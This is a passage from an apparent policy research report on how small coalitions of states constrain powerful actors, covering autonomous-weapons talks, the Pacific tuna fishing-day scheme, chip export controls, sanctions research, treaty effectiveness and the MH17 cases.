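Sceptics see the withdrawals as confirmation that such treaties bind only states already willing to comply. On this view, governments sign a ban when they have no use for the weapon, so their compliance is weak evidence of the treaty's effect. The same doubt applied to the 30% club's sulphur cuts. Ottawa's negotiators made this problem worse by refusing exceptions, because a strict treaty drives away the states whose behaviour matters most.

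Defenders reply that the treaty changes what outsiders can do without embarrassment. Adam Bower, a political scientist who has studied the mine ban, argues that a treaty can set a standard that even great powers must answer to, although they had no part in writing it. States outside a treaty that use a banned weapon tend to deny it or explain why their case is exceptional. Biden's officials defended sending Ukraine cluster shells as a temporary measure and passed on its written promises to keep them out of cities and record where they landed.

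Casualty figures partly support the treaty's defenders. Landmine Monitor, the campaign's research project, recorded about 9,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 1999 and about 3,500 in 2013. Members of the treaty have also destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. However, annual casualties were back above 6,000 in 2024, after new wars in which non-members and armed groups laid mines freely.

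Both sides are partly right. Stigma seems to work when a state outside the treaty loses little by giving up the weapon, and it works more reliably on companies and their investors than on armies. Russia has shown hardly any sign of being affected. The nuclear ban has had the least effect, because the states it targets think their survival may depend on nuclear weapons. Governments publicly shamed over human rights have responded similarly, conceding what they could easily give up and keeping what they relied on.

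### Autonomous weapons in the CCW

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving the strike. The operator who activates it may not know exactly what it will hit or when (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026). Members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have discussed these weapons since 2014. At their December 2021 review conference, they could not agree to start negotiations, and Human Rights Watch (2021) blamed the major military powers. Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners were already considering a separate process and comparing the deadlock to those that led to the landmine and cluster munition treaties.

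In 2023, the members instead gave a group of government experts the narrower task of drafting, by consensus, a "set of elements" of an instrument, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Netherlands chaired the group and kept a "rolling text", a draft it revised after each round of comments.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) tracks the growth in support for that text. In September 2025, Brazil read out a statement on behalf of 42 countries from several regions, saying that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations and that they were ready to begin. By September 2026, 76 countries had taken this position, alone or in a group. Seventy of them were CCW members, a majority of the 128. A majority is not enough to open negotiations in the CCW, so the count mainly showed how isolated the opponents were.

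The General Assembly had also passed annual resolutions on autonomous weapons since 2023, and in May 2025 it held consultations in New York that included countries outside the CCW. On 29 October 2026, its disarmament committee voted by 163 to 5, with nine abstentions, to call on the CCW to begin negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against, according to *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026). Magnus Løvold works for Lex International, a fund that supports a treaty, and has covered the talks in more detail than most newspapers. The vote shows that the idea has wide support but that its supporters are cautious, since they used a forum without a veto to send the question back to a forum with one.

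### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members had two proposals for a mandate before they met in Geneva on 16 November. *Cross-regional group of seven moves to launch AI weapons treaty talks* (Løvold, 2026) reported that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the committee responsible, proposed 30 days over two years.

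Russia blocked the agenda on the first morning by demanding that observers speak only at the end of each session. No other state supported the demand, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*, but Russia could block the agenda alone. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, kept the talks going informally all week. The United States proposed five more years of work on voluntary guidelines.

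*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the mandate shrank. The table lists the main steps.

| Time | What the experts would do |
| --- | --- |
| Before the conference | Negotiate a protocol, with a draft by 2028 |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol", a term nobody seemed able to explain |
| Friday night | Negotiate an instrument with binding and non-binding elements |
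| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" |
| Saturday, 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Russia had objected to the word "negotiate" and to any mention of prohibitions. Its delegation reportedly said it had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The experts will now work through 2027 and 2028 and then recommend a legal form for the instrument. Any member can still block a binding protocol.

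Russia was the most obstructive government, but two EU diplomats told Politico that the United States, Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*). Diplomats quoted by the Guardian thought that the Russians acted in bad faith but that the Americans were looking for wording everyone could accept (Antena 3, *„Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*). A different Russian position might therefore have produced a stronger mandate, though probably not a promise of binding law.

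*UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" and said that a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the outcome. The members have made some progress since 2021, because they have at least agreed to produce an instrument. But none of the powerful states has accepted a limit on what it may build or use, so the outcome barely reaches the first step of the scale.

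### Is anyone planning to leave?

No government has announced a breakaway process. Løvold thinks states serious about the problem will now have to negotiate elsewhere, and InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former military officers want governments to be ready to do so. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, expects governments to wait. He argues in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End* (Deen, 2026) that an equivalent of the Oslo process depends on what the experts produce by 2028 and on whether the majority is willing to act if the experts fail.

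The supporters of rules on autonomous weapons seem more likely to wait than to leave and write their own treaty. Canada and Norway each acted within months of a failed review conference, and both processes set a deadline less than two years away. The supporters of autonomous weapons rules stayed after a similar failure in 2021. In the last hours of the 2026 conference, Ireland, Brazil, Belgium and Austria softened their demands because, a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, they feared going home with nothing. They would have had less to fear if another forum had been ready. A credible threat to leave could also have improved their bargaining position in Geneva, but their opponents had little reason to believe they would leave.

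If a process starts, the seven sponsors of the October proposal are the most likely core group. Austria, Ireland, Mexico and New Zealand helped lead the cluster munition talks, and Austria, Belgium and Mexico helped lead the mine talks. Austria's foreign minister called the November result disappointing and promised to keep working for rules, according to Al Bayan's *النمسا تطالب بقواعد واضحة لأسلحة الذكاء الاصطناعي والروبوتات القاتلة*. The 76 supporters of the draft text are a better guide to who else might join than the 163 votes in New York, which committed nobody to a binding treaty. Many African countries would probably take part, since the African Group has asked for binding rules.

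The United States, Russia and Israel would almost certainly stay out. France and Germany are harder to predict because reports of their positions conflict. IBTimes UK, citing NPR, lists both among the countries that wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, but Politico reported that France preferred a mixture of binding and non-binding provisions and Germany an "international instrument" instead of a protocol. China told the conference that it supported a new protocol or was open to one, according to Antena 3. However, it has previously defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly, as systems that nobody can switch off once they are running, that supporting a protocol might not require it to give up anything.

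The organisers would also have to choose a forum. Stop Killer Robots, the main campaign group, has suggested the General Assembly, where every country can take part and a majority can adopt a text. The United States and Russia could attend and argue for exceptions but could not prevent a vote. A conference like the one in Ottawa could limit full participation to governments that already accept the aim. It would be faster but would leave more of the world's military powers outside from the start.

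Autonomous weapons would be harder to stigmatize than mines were, because their use is harder to prove. An unexploded bomblet shows which weapon was used, and its markings often show who made it. A drone that chose its own target may leave the same wreckage as one with a human pilot, so a government accused of breaking the norm could say that a person had approved the strike. Experts disagree about whether fully autonomous weapons are already in use. IBTimes UK quotes a German news agency's report that there is no evidence of it, while Løvold refers to reports that such weapons have killed civilians in Ukraine.

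Autonomous weapons are also becoming more valuable. Hegseth has called drones the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation. Humans still control most of them, but jamming the radio link between pilot and drone is a common defence, and a drone that finds its own target does not need the link. By contrast, a 1996 Red Cross study endorsed by retired generals found anti-personnel mines to be of limited military use. Poland and the Baltic states still left the mine ban for a weapon that many officers had considered obsolete, so they would be unlikely to give up one that their armies are learning to depend on.

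## How much depends on controlling something the powerful actor needs?

Eight Pacific island states control a chokepoint, meaning an input or territory that a powerful actor needs and cannot soon replace, because foreign fishing fleets need their waters. They have used it to triple what they earn from fishing access, which probably makes them the strongest evidence that a small coalition of affected states can constrain powerful actors. The countries that wrote the mine and nuclear bans had nothing to withhold from the states that refused to sign.

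### The Parties to the Nauru Agreement

The eight are the Federated States of Micronesia, Kiribati, the Marshall Islands, Nauru, Palau, Papua New Guinea, Solomon Islands and Tuvalu. They call themselves the Parties to the Nauru Agreement (PNA), after the 1982 agreement under which they manage shared fish stocks. Tokelau, a New Zealand territory, takes part in their fishing scheme. The PNA has an office and a chief executive, so it is a small standing body rather than an ad hoc coalition, but like the coalitions, it excludes the actors it wants to constrain.

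Most of the fish is skipjack, the cheap tuna in cans. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Adaptive management of fisheries in response to climate change* (2021) puts the average catch in PNA waters by purse seiners, which surround a school with a net and pull the bottom shut, at 1.4 million tonnes a year between 2014 and 2018. That was more than half of all the tuna caught in the western and central Pacific and almost 30% of the world's catch. The PNA (2026) estimated in its June ministerial communiqué that its waters supply around half of the world's tuna for canning.

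For a long time, Pacific island states received only a small share of the value of their skipjack. *Stabilising cooperation through pragmatic tolerance* (Yeeting, Weikard and colleagues, 2017) cites older estimates of 3–6% of the landed value. A fleet that disliked one country's terms could buy a licence from a neighbour and wait for the fish to swim there.

### How the Vessel Day Scheme works

In 2007 the PNA began replacing annual licences with the sale of fishing days, and the new system was fully operating by about 2012. Each year the members agree on how many days in total purse seiners may fish in their combined waters. For 2025 they chose 45,033, including 1,000 for Tokelau, based on how much the boats had fished in 2010, according to PNA's *TAE for 2025 for Purse Seine VDS* (2024). They divide the days using a confidential formula based largely on past fishing. In 2014 Papua New Guinea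 had more than 15,000 days and Palau had 510.

Each country sells fleets its fishing days for at least $8,000 apiece. Skipjack follow warm water across the Pacific, east towards Kiribati in El Niño years and west towards Papua New Guinea in La Niña years. A country that the fish have left can sell its days to another member whose waters the fleets want to fish, so it has less reason to cut its price.

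PNA's *Palau Arrangement for the Management of the Western Pacific Fishery as Amended* (2025) sets the rules for counting fishing days. Fishing includes searching for fish, even if the boat catches nothing. For each day it fishes, a boat between 50 and 80 metres long uses one day, a shorter boat uses half a day, and a longer boat uses a day and a half. Every boat must transmit its position at least once an hour. If its transmitter fails, it must send reports every four hours or stow its gear and head for port.

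Suppose a boat fishes for 200 days and pays the minimum price for each day. Tuna sells for $1,641 a tonne, the average price of Thai imports in 2025 (Vidal, Ruaia and Heather, 2026, *Overview of Tuna Fisheries in the Western and Central Pacific Ocean*). A catch of 30 tonnes a day is realistic. The *Written statement of the Parties to the Nauru Agreement Office* (2024), submitted to the International Court of Justice, gives an average catch of about 1.45 million tonnes a year, or 32 tonnes for each day under the cap.

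| Boat | Catch per day | Value of the year's catch | Days it must buy | Fee | Fee as a share of the catch |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 70 metres, normal year | 30 tonnes | $9.8 million | 200 | $1.6 million | 16% |
| 70 metres, bad year | 15 tonnes | $4.9 million | 200 | $1.6 million | 33% |
| 85 metres, normal year | 30 tonnes | $9.8 million | 300 | $2.4 million | 24% |

If the owner of the 70-metre boat refused to pay the $1.6 million fee, they would lose access to $9.8 million of fish in a normal year. By the bargaining test, paying is the better choice unless the boat could catch nearly as much somewhere else. The fee also stays the same when the catch is poor, so the fleet bears most of the risk. The Republic of Kiribati's *Fishing License Revenues in Kiribati* (2026) reports that the catch in its waters fell by 56% in 2024, while its licence revenue fell by only 2%.

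### What the fleets gave up

By Kiribati's figures, the members' combined revenue rose from $160 million in 2010 to $502 million in 2024. It had already passed $450 million by 2016, according to FAO. SeafoodSource's *PNA posts record setting USD 500 million in revenues for 2018* (2019) gives a figure for 2018 that is almost the same as the one for 2024. US prices rose by about a quarter between those years, so the same revenue bought about a fifth less in 2024. After its officials met in March, the PNA (2026) reported only that revenue was holding steady.

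The coalition very probably caused the early rise. RNZ's *PNA fishing access costs rise* (2015) describes how members limited the supply of fishing days to drive up the price. The minimum price rose by a third in January 2015, and companies were already asking the Marshall Islands for 2016 days. Many fleets were paying well above the minimum, because selling every day under the present cap at that price would bring in only about $360 million. High tuna prices helped in some years. But before 2011 Kiribati generally earned less than A$50 million a year however much the boats caught, and it now earns far more even when catches are low.

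Powerful governments and their fleets also accepted terms they had resisted. RNZ's *PNA countries agree to crank up fees* reports that the members warned the American industry that the $63 million a year it had agreed to pay was not enough. American boat owners later agreed to pay $12,600 a day, up from $9,380, for fewer fishing days, according to Saving Seafood, an industry group. Samoa News' *US-Pacific Tuna Treaty vital, as it delivers US$50 million boost to the region* (2026) reports that the US government separately pays Pacific states $60 million a year under a treaty that runs to 2033. That is up from $21 million, but by then Washington was competing with China for influence in the region, so tuna may explain only part of the increase.

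The European Union resisted the scheme longest. Its mostly Spanish boats used to fish off Kiribati outside the scheme for $2,207 a day, and Kiribati received $8 million in European aid in return. Other PNA members pressed Kiribati to end the exemption. When Kiribati ended it in 2015, the EU rejected the scheme's terms and its boats left. In 2023 the EU accepted the scheme. This reversal is the best evidence that the coalition changed a powerful actor's conduct. Kiribati could wait because the EU provides only a small share of its fishing revenue.

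According to Vidal and colleagues, the number of purse seiners from Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United States in the region fell from 142 in 2012 to 70 in 2024, while Pacific island states had a record 167 in 2025. Some of the island states' boats belong to foreign companies that adapted by registering locally to get cheaper access. Even so, Scoop's *Forum Leaders Updated On Pacific Fisheries And Security Cooperation To Protect Tuna* reports that fleets from members of the wider regional fisheries agency now take 61% of the value of the catch in Pacific waters, up from 38% a decade ago.

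The scheme has been less effective at limiting the catch. The East-West Center calls this the main criticism of the scheme, since it caps fishing days and boats can still catch more each day with deeper nets and better technology. Purse seiners took a record 2.1 million tonnes from the region in 2024, although the PNA had not raised its cap. Scientists still consider the stocks healthy.

### Why the members stay

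Access fees made up between 28% and 98% of government revenue in six of the nine participants in 2016. These six therefore have a strong interest in keeping the price up, but they could not afford to close their waters for long, and each has a reason to sell a few extra days.

Yeeting and colleagues used data from 2014 to estimate what each member would gain by leaving. If all eight obeyed every rule, they would earn $261 million together. A member that left alone and let boats fish without limit would earn at least as much as it would by staying and obeying. Kiribati, for example, would earn $95 million instead of $67 million.

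In practice, members broke the rules but stayed in the group. Boats fished about 7,600 days that nobody deducted from the limits, and American boats paid $5,500 a day when the minimum was about $6,000. Foreign partners provided about $116 million in aid, jobs and dividends, partly in return for such favours. Including these benefits, the members' total was $327 million. Yeeting and colleagues conclude that the group held together partly because it tolerated small violations. They also find that it would do better in the long run by obeying the rules, once the cost of overfishing is counted.

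The calculation probably overstates the incentive to leave, because it values a departing member's fishing days at the PNA's minimum price. If Kiribati left and sold unlimited access to some of the best fishing grounds in the Pacific, that price would fall for everyone, including Kiribati.

Under the scheme as it stood in 2014, a member that exceeded its limit by 100 days or more was supposed to lose 120% of the excess the following year, but monitoring and enforcement were weak. The PNA has since set up a new compliance regime, which produced its first annual report in 2026. A boat must be on the PNA's register to fish, but the chief executive can strike it off only if no member objects. Each member therefore has a veto over removal, but the governments of Japan, China and the United States do not, because they are not members.

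### The commission and the law of the sea

Those governments do have seats on the Western and Central Pacific Fisheries Commission, set up in 2004 to manage the region's tuna. It has 26 members and normally decides by consensus. Since 2009 its rules have banned longliners, which catch tuna on baited hooks, from transferring their catch to cargo ships on the high seas unless using a port is "impracticable". The members were supposed to define that word by 2012 and still have not, according to Media OutReach Newswire's *Tuna fleets keep crews at sea ahead of Vanuatu meeting* (2026), a release on behalf of the Marshall Islands' fisheries authority. Its analysis of ship movements found that in 41% of comparable transfers a suitable port was at least as close as the cargo ship.

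Distant-water fishing nations have also tried to have fishing limits assigned to the country where a boat is registered, instead of the country whose waters it fishes in. This would have given the fleets' own governments control of the scarce fishing days. Radio New Zealand's *PNA countries oppose ‘flag state’ push* (2017) reports that the PNA refused.

The commission can agree on some things. Samoa News' *Pacific tuna stocks at center of regional fisheries talks in Port Vila* reports that the commission adopted management procedures for skipjack in 2022 and South Pacific albacore in 2025. It has also strengthened the PNA's cap. A WCPFC record of national limits shows that the commission's conservation measure lists the 45,033-day limit and leaves the PNA to manage it, so the fishing powers have formally accepted a limit that they do not run. The PNA also needs the commission to limit fishing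 on the high seas, where boats pay the islands nothing. Yeeting and colleagues estimate that about 6,500 of the days counted against the members' limits in 2014 were spent fishing on the high seas.

The coalition owes even more to the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which gives a coastal state sovereign rights over fish within 200 nautical miles of its shore. Without those zones, the islands would control little more than a strip of water along each coast. Purse seiners cannot easily move to the high seas, as the driftnet boats did, because many of the best fishing grounds lie inside the zones.

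The legal right was not enough to make fleets pay. Until the early 1990s, US law did not recognise a coastal state's authority over tuna, because tuna migrate. When Solomon Islands seized an American tuna boat in 1984, the United States banned imports of its fish. The United States agreed to a regional treaty in 1987, after Kiribati sold fishing rights to the Soviet Union. The law of the sea had given the islands rights to sell, but they earned little from them for about two more decades, until they stopped competing with one another for buyers and the price rose.

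Climate change could weaken their position. Under a high-emissions scenario, FAO expects the purse-seine catch in PNA waters to fall by about 10% by 2050 as tuna move east and into the high seas. More of the fishery would then depend on the commission.

### Advanced chips

The machines that make advanced computer chips are a narrower chokepoint. Only ASML, a Dutch company, makes extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on silicon. Only ASML and Japan's Nikon make the best machines of the previous generation. Japan's Tokyo Electron and three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, dominate the market for equipment used in many of the other steps of chipmaking.

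The obvious forum for controlling this equipment was the Wassenaar Arrangement, a standing body with 42 members and a secretariat in Vienna. Since 1996 its members have agreed on lists of weapons and of goods with both civilian and military uses, and each government decides for itself which exports to license. Adding anything to the lists requires consensus among the members, including Russia. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments had little hope of getting its consent to important new controls. The arrangement's founding document also bars members from directing it against any state or group of states, and the United States wanted to keep the equipment from China in particular.

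Wassenaar had still been useful earlier. Its list already covered EUV machines, which gave the Dutch government a legal basis when, from 2019, it withheld permission to ship one to China.

In October 2022 the United States, acting alone, restricted sales of advanced AI chips and American chipmaking equipment to China. American manufacturers feared that Dutch and Japanese competitors would take their customers. The three governments reached an agreement in January 2023 but never published it. Japan's controls on 23 types of equipment took effect in July, and Dutch controls on ASML's better non-EUV machines followed in September. Neither country named China in its rules.

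A great power led this coalition, so it shows the power of a chokepoint but not what weak states can do alone. Washington could threaten to block foreign machines that contained American technology. The Netherlands and Japan controlled much of the chokepoint but had shown little interest in using it this way, and China was one of their companies' largest markets. If the Dutch government tried to use ASML against American AI developers, it would face the same pressure from Washington, this time to hold back.

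The three governments were also trying to deny China a capability, not to change anyone's behavior, so the effect has to be measured by what Chinese AI developers could not do. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American developers within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said serving customers used up most of Alibaba's computing capacity. The same month, Zhipu limited new subscriptions to its coding service because it was short of capacity. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who supports the controls, has estimated that Huawei's AI chips for 2026 would provide only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's.

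The quality of Chinese models suffered less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023. The controls may have limited the number of customers and experiments Chinese developers could support more than the quality of their best models. We also can't separate the effect of the equipment controls from that of the American restrictions on selling finished chips.

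### Evasion and substitution

Chinese chipmakers bought heavily before the equipment rules took effect and kept buying the older machines that remained legal. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from about a seventh in 2022 to about two-fifths in 2024. In August 2023 Huawei released a phone with an advanced chip that the Chinese manufacturer SMIC had made without EUV machines. SMIC printed the chip's fine patterns in several passes, which is slower and wastes more chips. Huawei also obtained large numbers of chip components from Taiwan's TSMC through an intermediary.

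Finished chips also leaked. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to divert servers containing restricted chips to China. The alleged scheme involved about $2.5 billion of sales to a company in South-East Asia. Developers can also make up for a shortage of chips by training on the outputs of a stronger model. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude.

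A full substitute for the machines will take longer. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built a prototype EUV machine. It had not yet produced working chips, and people close to the project thought 2030 was a realistic date for that.

The United States also loosened its own restrictions. In January 2026 it began to consider licences to sell China Nvidia's H200, a much better chip than those it had previously allowed. By then China had shown that it too controlled something the United States needed. After China tightened controls on rare earth exports in October 2025, Washington agreed to suspend for a year a rule that extended American export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies.

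### When a chokepoint works

Other small groups have tried to exploit a chokepoint and failed. In 1974 several Latin American countries agreed to tax banana exports, a trade that three American companies dominated. Ecuador, the largest exporter, stayed out. Honduras set its tax at 50 cents a box and then halved it after one of the companies, United Brands, paid a $1.25 million bribe. Unlike the banana exporters, the PNA and the chip coalition included nearly all of the important suppliers.

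Even a coalition that includes every supplier can lose its leverage if the target finds a substitute. In 1974 Jamaica sharply raised its tax on bauxite, the ore of aluminium, and its bauxite revenue rose several-fold. Over the following decade, aluminium companies moved much of their production to countries such as Australia and Guinea. A chokepoint can be valuable for years and still be temporary, and each use of it gives the target another reason to look for a substitute. This risk is greater for chipmaking equipment than for tuna, because China has spent heavily on replacing ASML, while tuna boats have no substitute for the Pacific.

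Coalition members can keep restricting access more easily when they profit from it. Each PNA member earns money from the scarcity it helps to create. Dutch and Japanese companies lose sales when their governments refuse a licence, so those governments need another reason to continue, such as a security interest or fear of Washington. A coalition that uses a chokepoint to stop dangerous conduct will usually face similar losses. It could compensate the member that loses most, but neither the PNA nor the chip coalition has had to do this on a large scale.

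Finally, the members must be able to detect cheating, by the target and by one another. A purse seiner is easy to track because it is large, carries an observer and reports its position every hour. A lithography machine is about as easy to track, because it weighs many tonnes and depends on the manufacturer for spare parts and servicing. AI chips are harder to track because they are small enough to resell through a chain of companies, and most known smuggling cases involve chips rather than the machines that make them.

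## What do standing bodies deliver that small coalitions cannot?

Few coalitions can profit from restraint as the Pacific islands have. The best argument for standing bodies is that they give governments other reasons to keep cooperating, and that their rules and records remain after a coalition breaks up.

### Why sanctions coalitions come apart

In January 1980 President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union, which had just invaded Afghanistan. Eight days later Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community promised not to replace the withheld grain. Argentina dropped out after the Soviet Union offered it 25% more than the market price. Australia and Canada began selling more too. Soviet grain imports reached a record 31 million tonnes that year, and President Reagan lifted the embargo three months after he took office.

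Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, calls this backsliding. He wanted to explain why earlier studies had found that sanctions worked no better, and sometimes worse, when more countries joined in. His data on 110 episodes between 1914 and 1990 fitted neither of two possible explanations: that countries seek partners mainly for their hardest disputes, or that a coalition unites around a principle, such as respect for borders, and then cannot compromise on it. For instance, cooperation was no more common in territorial disputes, and appeals to sovereignty did not make sanctions last longer.

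The backing of an international organisation did make a difference. Drezner's regression gives each sanctions episode a score, with higher scores meaning the target is more likely to make large concessions. The table uses his coefficients to compare coalitions with a country imposing sanctions alone, other things being equal.

| Cooperation from other countries | Score without an organisation's backing | Score with it |
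| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 (the baseline) | – |
| Minor | −0.59 | −0.16 |
| Modest | −1.19 | +0.16 |
| Significant | −1.78 | +0.48 |

Ad hoc coalitions did worse than a country acting alone, and the larger ones did worst. Coalitions backed by an organisation did far better than those without one, but only slightly better than a single country. Chance could explain differences as small as those in the last column. For a weak state that cannot hurt the target alone, the gap between the two columns matters most.

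Drezner infers that targets held out against ad hoc coalitions because they expected the coalitions to collapse. Leaks in the sanctions were not the weakness. When cooperation was significant, sanctions cost the target almost as much without an organisation's backing (3.3% of national income) as with it (3.7%). In the bargaining test, a larger coalition raises s, the share of the target's business at risk, but may lower p, the chance that the members carry out the threat.

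An organisation can raise p in several ways. It can channel money to members that are losing trade, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings let members check that the others are still taking part. A government can also tell its own exporters that it must honour a UN decision. And a government that leaves an organised effort damages an institution it may need later.

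However, Drezner could not observe what targets expected. Organisations may also choose to back coalitions that were already solid, which would make their support look more useful than it was. Only 24 episodes had an organisation's support, and the United States led more than half of the sanctions, so the data provide little evidence about weak states that confront a strong one. Bapat and Morgan (2009) later used a larger dataset, covering 1971 to 2000, and found that multilateral sanctions succeeded more often than unilateral ones. This casts doubt on the finding that ad hoc cooperation is worse than none, and on the negative scores in the table, but not on the idea that an organisation helps.

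### Which treaties achieve their aims

Standing bodies also negotiate and administer many treaties, but most of those treaties seem to do little. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed all 224 quantitative evaluations they could find and statistically combined the results of the 82 better ones. They screened 24,096 records to find them, according to Democracy Without Borders' *Most existing international treaties do not work, study concludes*. Trade and finance treaties consistently had the intended effects, but treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, security and the sea did not.

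Outside trade and finance, enforcement, such as financial penalties or expulsion, was the only design choice associated with better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency rules made no measurable difference. This is evidence against relying on reporting alone, as the Hiroshima code for AI developers does.

The review is less conclusive about individual treaties. Poirier and Hoffman report in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the most harmful effects, including more child labour. But every UN member except the United States has joined it, so researchers have almost no non-members to compare with its members. Selection may also explain part of enforcement's good record, because governments most readily accept penalties for breaking rules they expect to keep.

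Two of the results favour small groups. Treaties negotiated in smaller forums tended to do better, which Poirier and Hoffman think may be because large consensus negotiations weaken the text. Effects were largest around the time of signing, smaller at ratification and absent when the treaty took effect. Isaksen similarly found that most of the change in sulphur emissions came before the Helsinki Protocol was in force. On this evidence, the best design would be a small group that writes the rules and an institution that can punish governments for breaking them.

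### How many organisations are alive?

An institution can enforce rules only if it functions. *Life, Death, or Zombie?* (Gray, 2018) examined 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013. It classed an organisation as dead if the *Yearbook of International Organizations* omitted it or listed it as inactive, and as a zombie if it still met but its members traded less with one another than their size and distance would predict. About 52% were alive, 38% were zombies and 10% were dead.

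The Arab Maghreb Union, which five North African countries founded in 1989, held no full meeting for 18 years before 2012. Gray finds that organisations are more likely to stay active when they can attract good staff and give them some independence. Her measure misses organisations that become useful for another purpose. She gives the example of the Economic Community of West African States, which made little progress on trade but developed what many regard as Africa's most effective peacekeeping system.

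Gray (2026) argues in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality* that an organisation that does very little can still preserve legal authority and expertise cheaply, and that governments can revive it when politics change. She also says that organisations very rarely die outright, but that depends on how death is defined and which period is studied. Of 561 intergovernmental organisations created between 1815 and 2005, 218 had ceased to exist by 2015. Standing bodies are therefore not always permanent, but an ad hoc coalition that stops meeting usually leaves no legal powers to revive.

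### Flight MH17

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency for air travel, had a dormant power of this kind. Its governing Council can settle disputes between states under the 1944 Chicago Convention, but it first ruled on the merits of one in May 2025, in a case about Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17.

On 17 July 2014, a surface-to-air missile destroyed a Malaysia Airlines plane over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed forces were fighting the Ukrainian government. All 298 people on board died, 196 of them Dutch. Within weeks, several affected states formed a joint investigation team, which came to include the Netherlands, Australia, Belgium, Malaysia and Ukraine. A year later, Malaysia asked the Security Council on the team's behalf to set up an international tribunal. Eleven members voted in favour and three abstained, but Russia vetoed the proposal, according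 to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution on Tribunal for Malaysia Airlines Crash*.

The five countries then supported a prosecution in the Netherlands. In November 2022 a court in The Hague convicted three men in their absence, sentenced them to life in prison, and acquitted a fourth man. None of the three has served any of his sentence.

In March 2022, the Netherlands and Australia also took Russia itself to ICAO, arguing that Russia had broken the convention's ban on using weapons against civil aircraft in flight. The Council agreed on 12 May 2025, by a large majority according to the Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025). The Council later ordered Russia to negotiate reparations, according to Australian Aviation's *Russia ordered to pay reparations for MH17 attack*.

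The European Court of Human Rights reached the same conclusion that July. It also held Russia responsible for the additional suffering that its denials and its obstruction of the investigations had caused the victims' families (Government of the Netherlands, *European Court of Human Rights*, 2025). The court could rule because its jurisdiction covered events until September 2022, when Russia ceased to be bound by the European Convention on Human Rights.

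Russia has not admitted responsibility, paid compensation or handed anyone over. It stopped taking part in the ICAO case in 2024. The Kremlin's spokesman said of the European judgment that "we consider it void", according to *European Court Rules Russia Responsible for MH17 Downing, War Crimes in Ukraine*.

Russia appealed the ICAO decision to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, in September 2025. According to the American Society of International Law (ASIL), Russia argues that the Chicago Convention does not apply during armed conflict and that the ICAO Council mishandled the evidence. Russia filed its written case on 29 June 2026 and still rejects the demand for talks on reparations, according to TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*. In November its foreign ministry said that the ICAO decision was frozen, as ПРАЙМ's *Россия в суде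 ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026) reported. That is correct, because the Chicago Convention suspends such decisions until the court rules on the appeal.

Russia has not reached even the first step on the four-step scale, which is new words, but the affected states have obtained a legal record. Russian officials dismiss the investigation as the work of hostile countries, and a team of five affected states could not fully escape that charge. Russia will find it harder to say the same of the World Court, because it chose to go there. The small team was still indispensable, because it collected evidence while the Security Council was deadlocked, and the later cases drew on its work. The European judgment has since become a precedent for others. Eurojust, the EU's agency for cooperation between prosecutors, has published a report on how the court handled evidence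 in the case.

### The World Court's opinion on climate change

Vanuatu, a Pacific state with about 300,000 people, used the same court through the UN General Assembly, without having to name a defendant. The Assembly can ask the court for an advisory opinion, which states what the law is but is not binding. No permanent member of the Security Council can veto the request.

In 2011 Palau and the Marshall Islands sought support for an opinion on climate change, but they gave up when the United States opposed it. In 2019 a group of law students in Vanuatu revived the idea, and the government adopted it. Vanuatu assembled a core group of 18 countries, including other vulnerable states such as Bangladesh and a large emitter, Germany. The group spent months negotiating the wording of the question. By March 2023 the request had more than 130 co-sponsors, and the Assembly adopted it without a vote.

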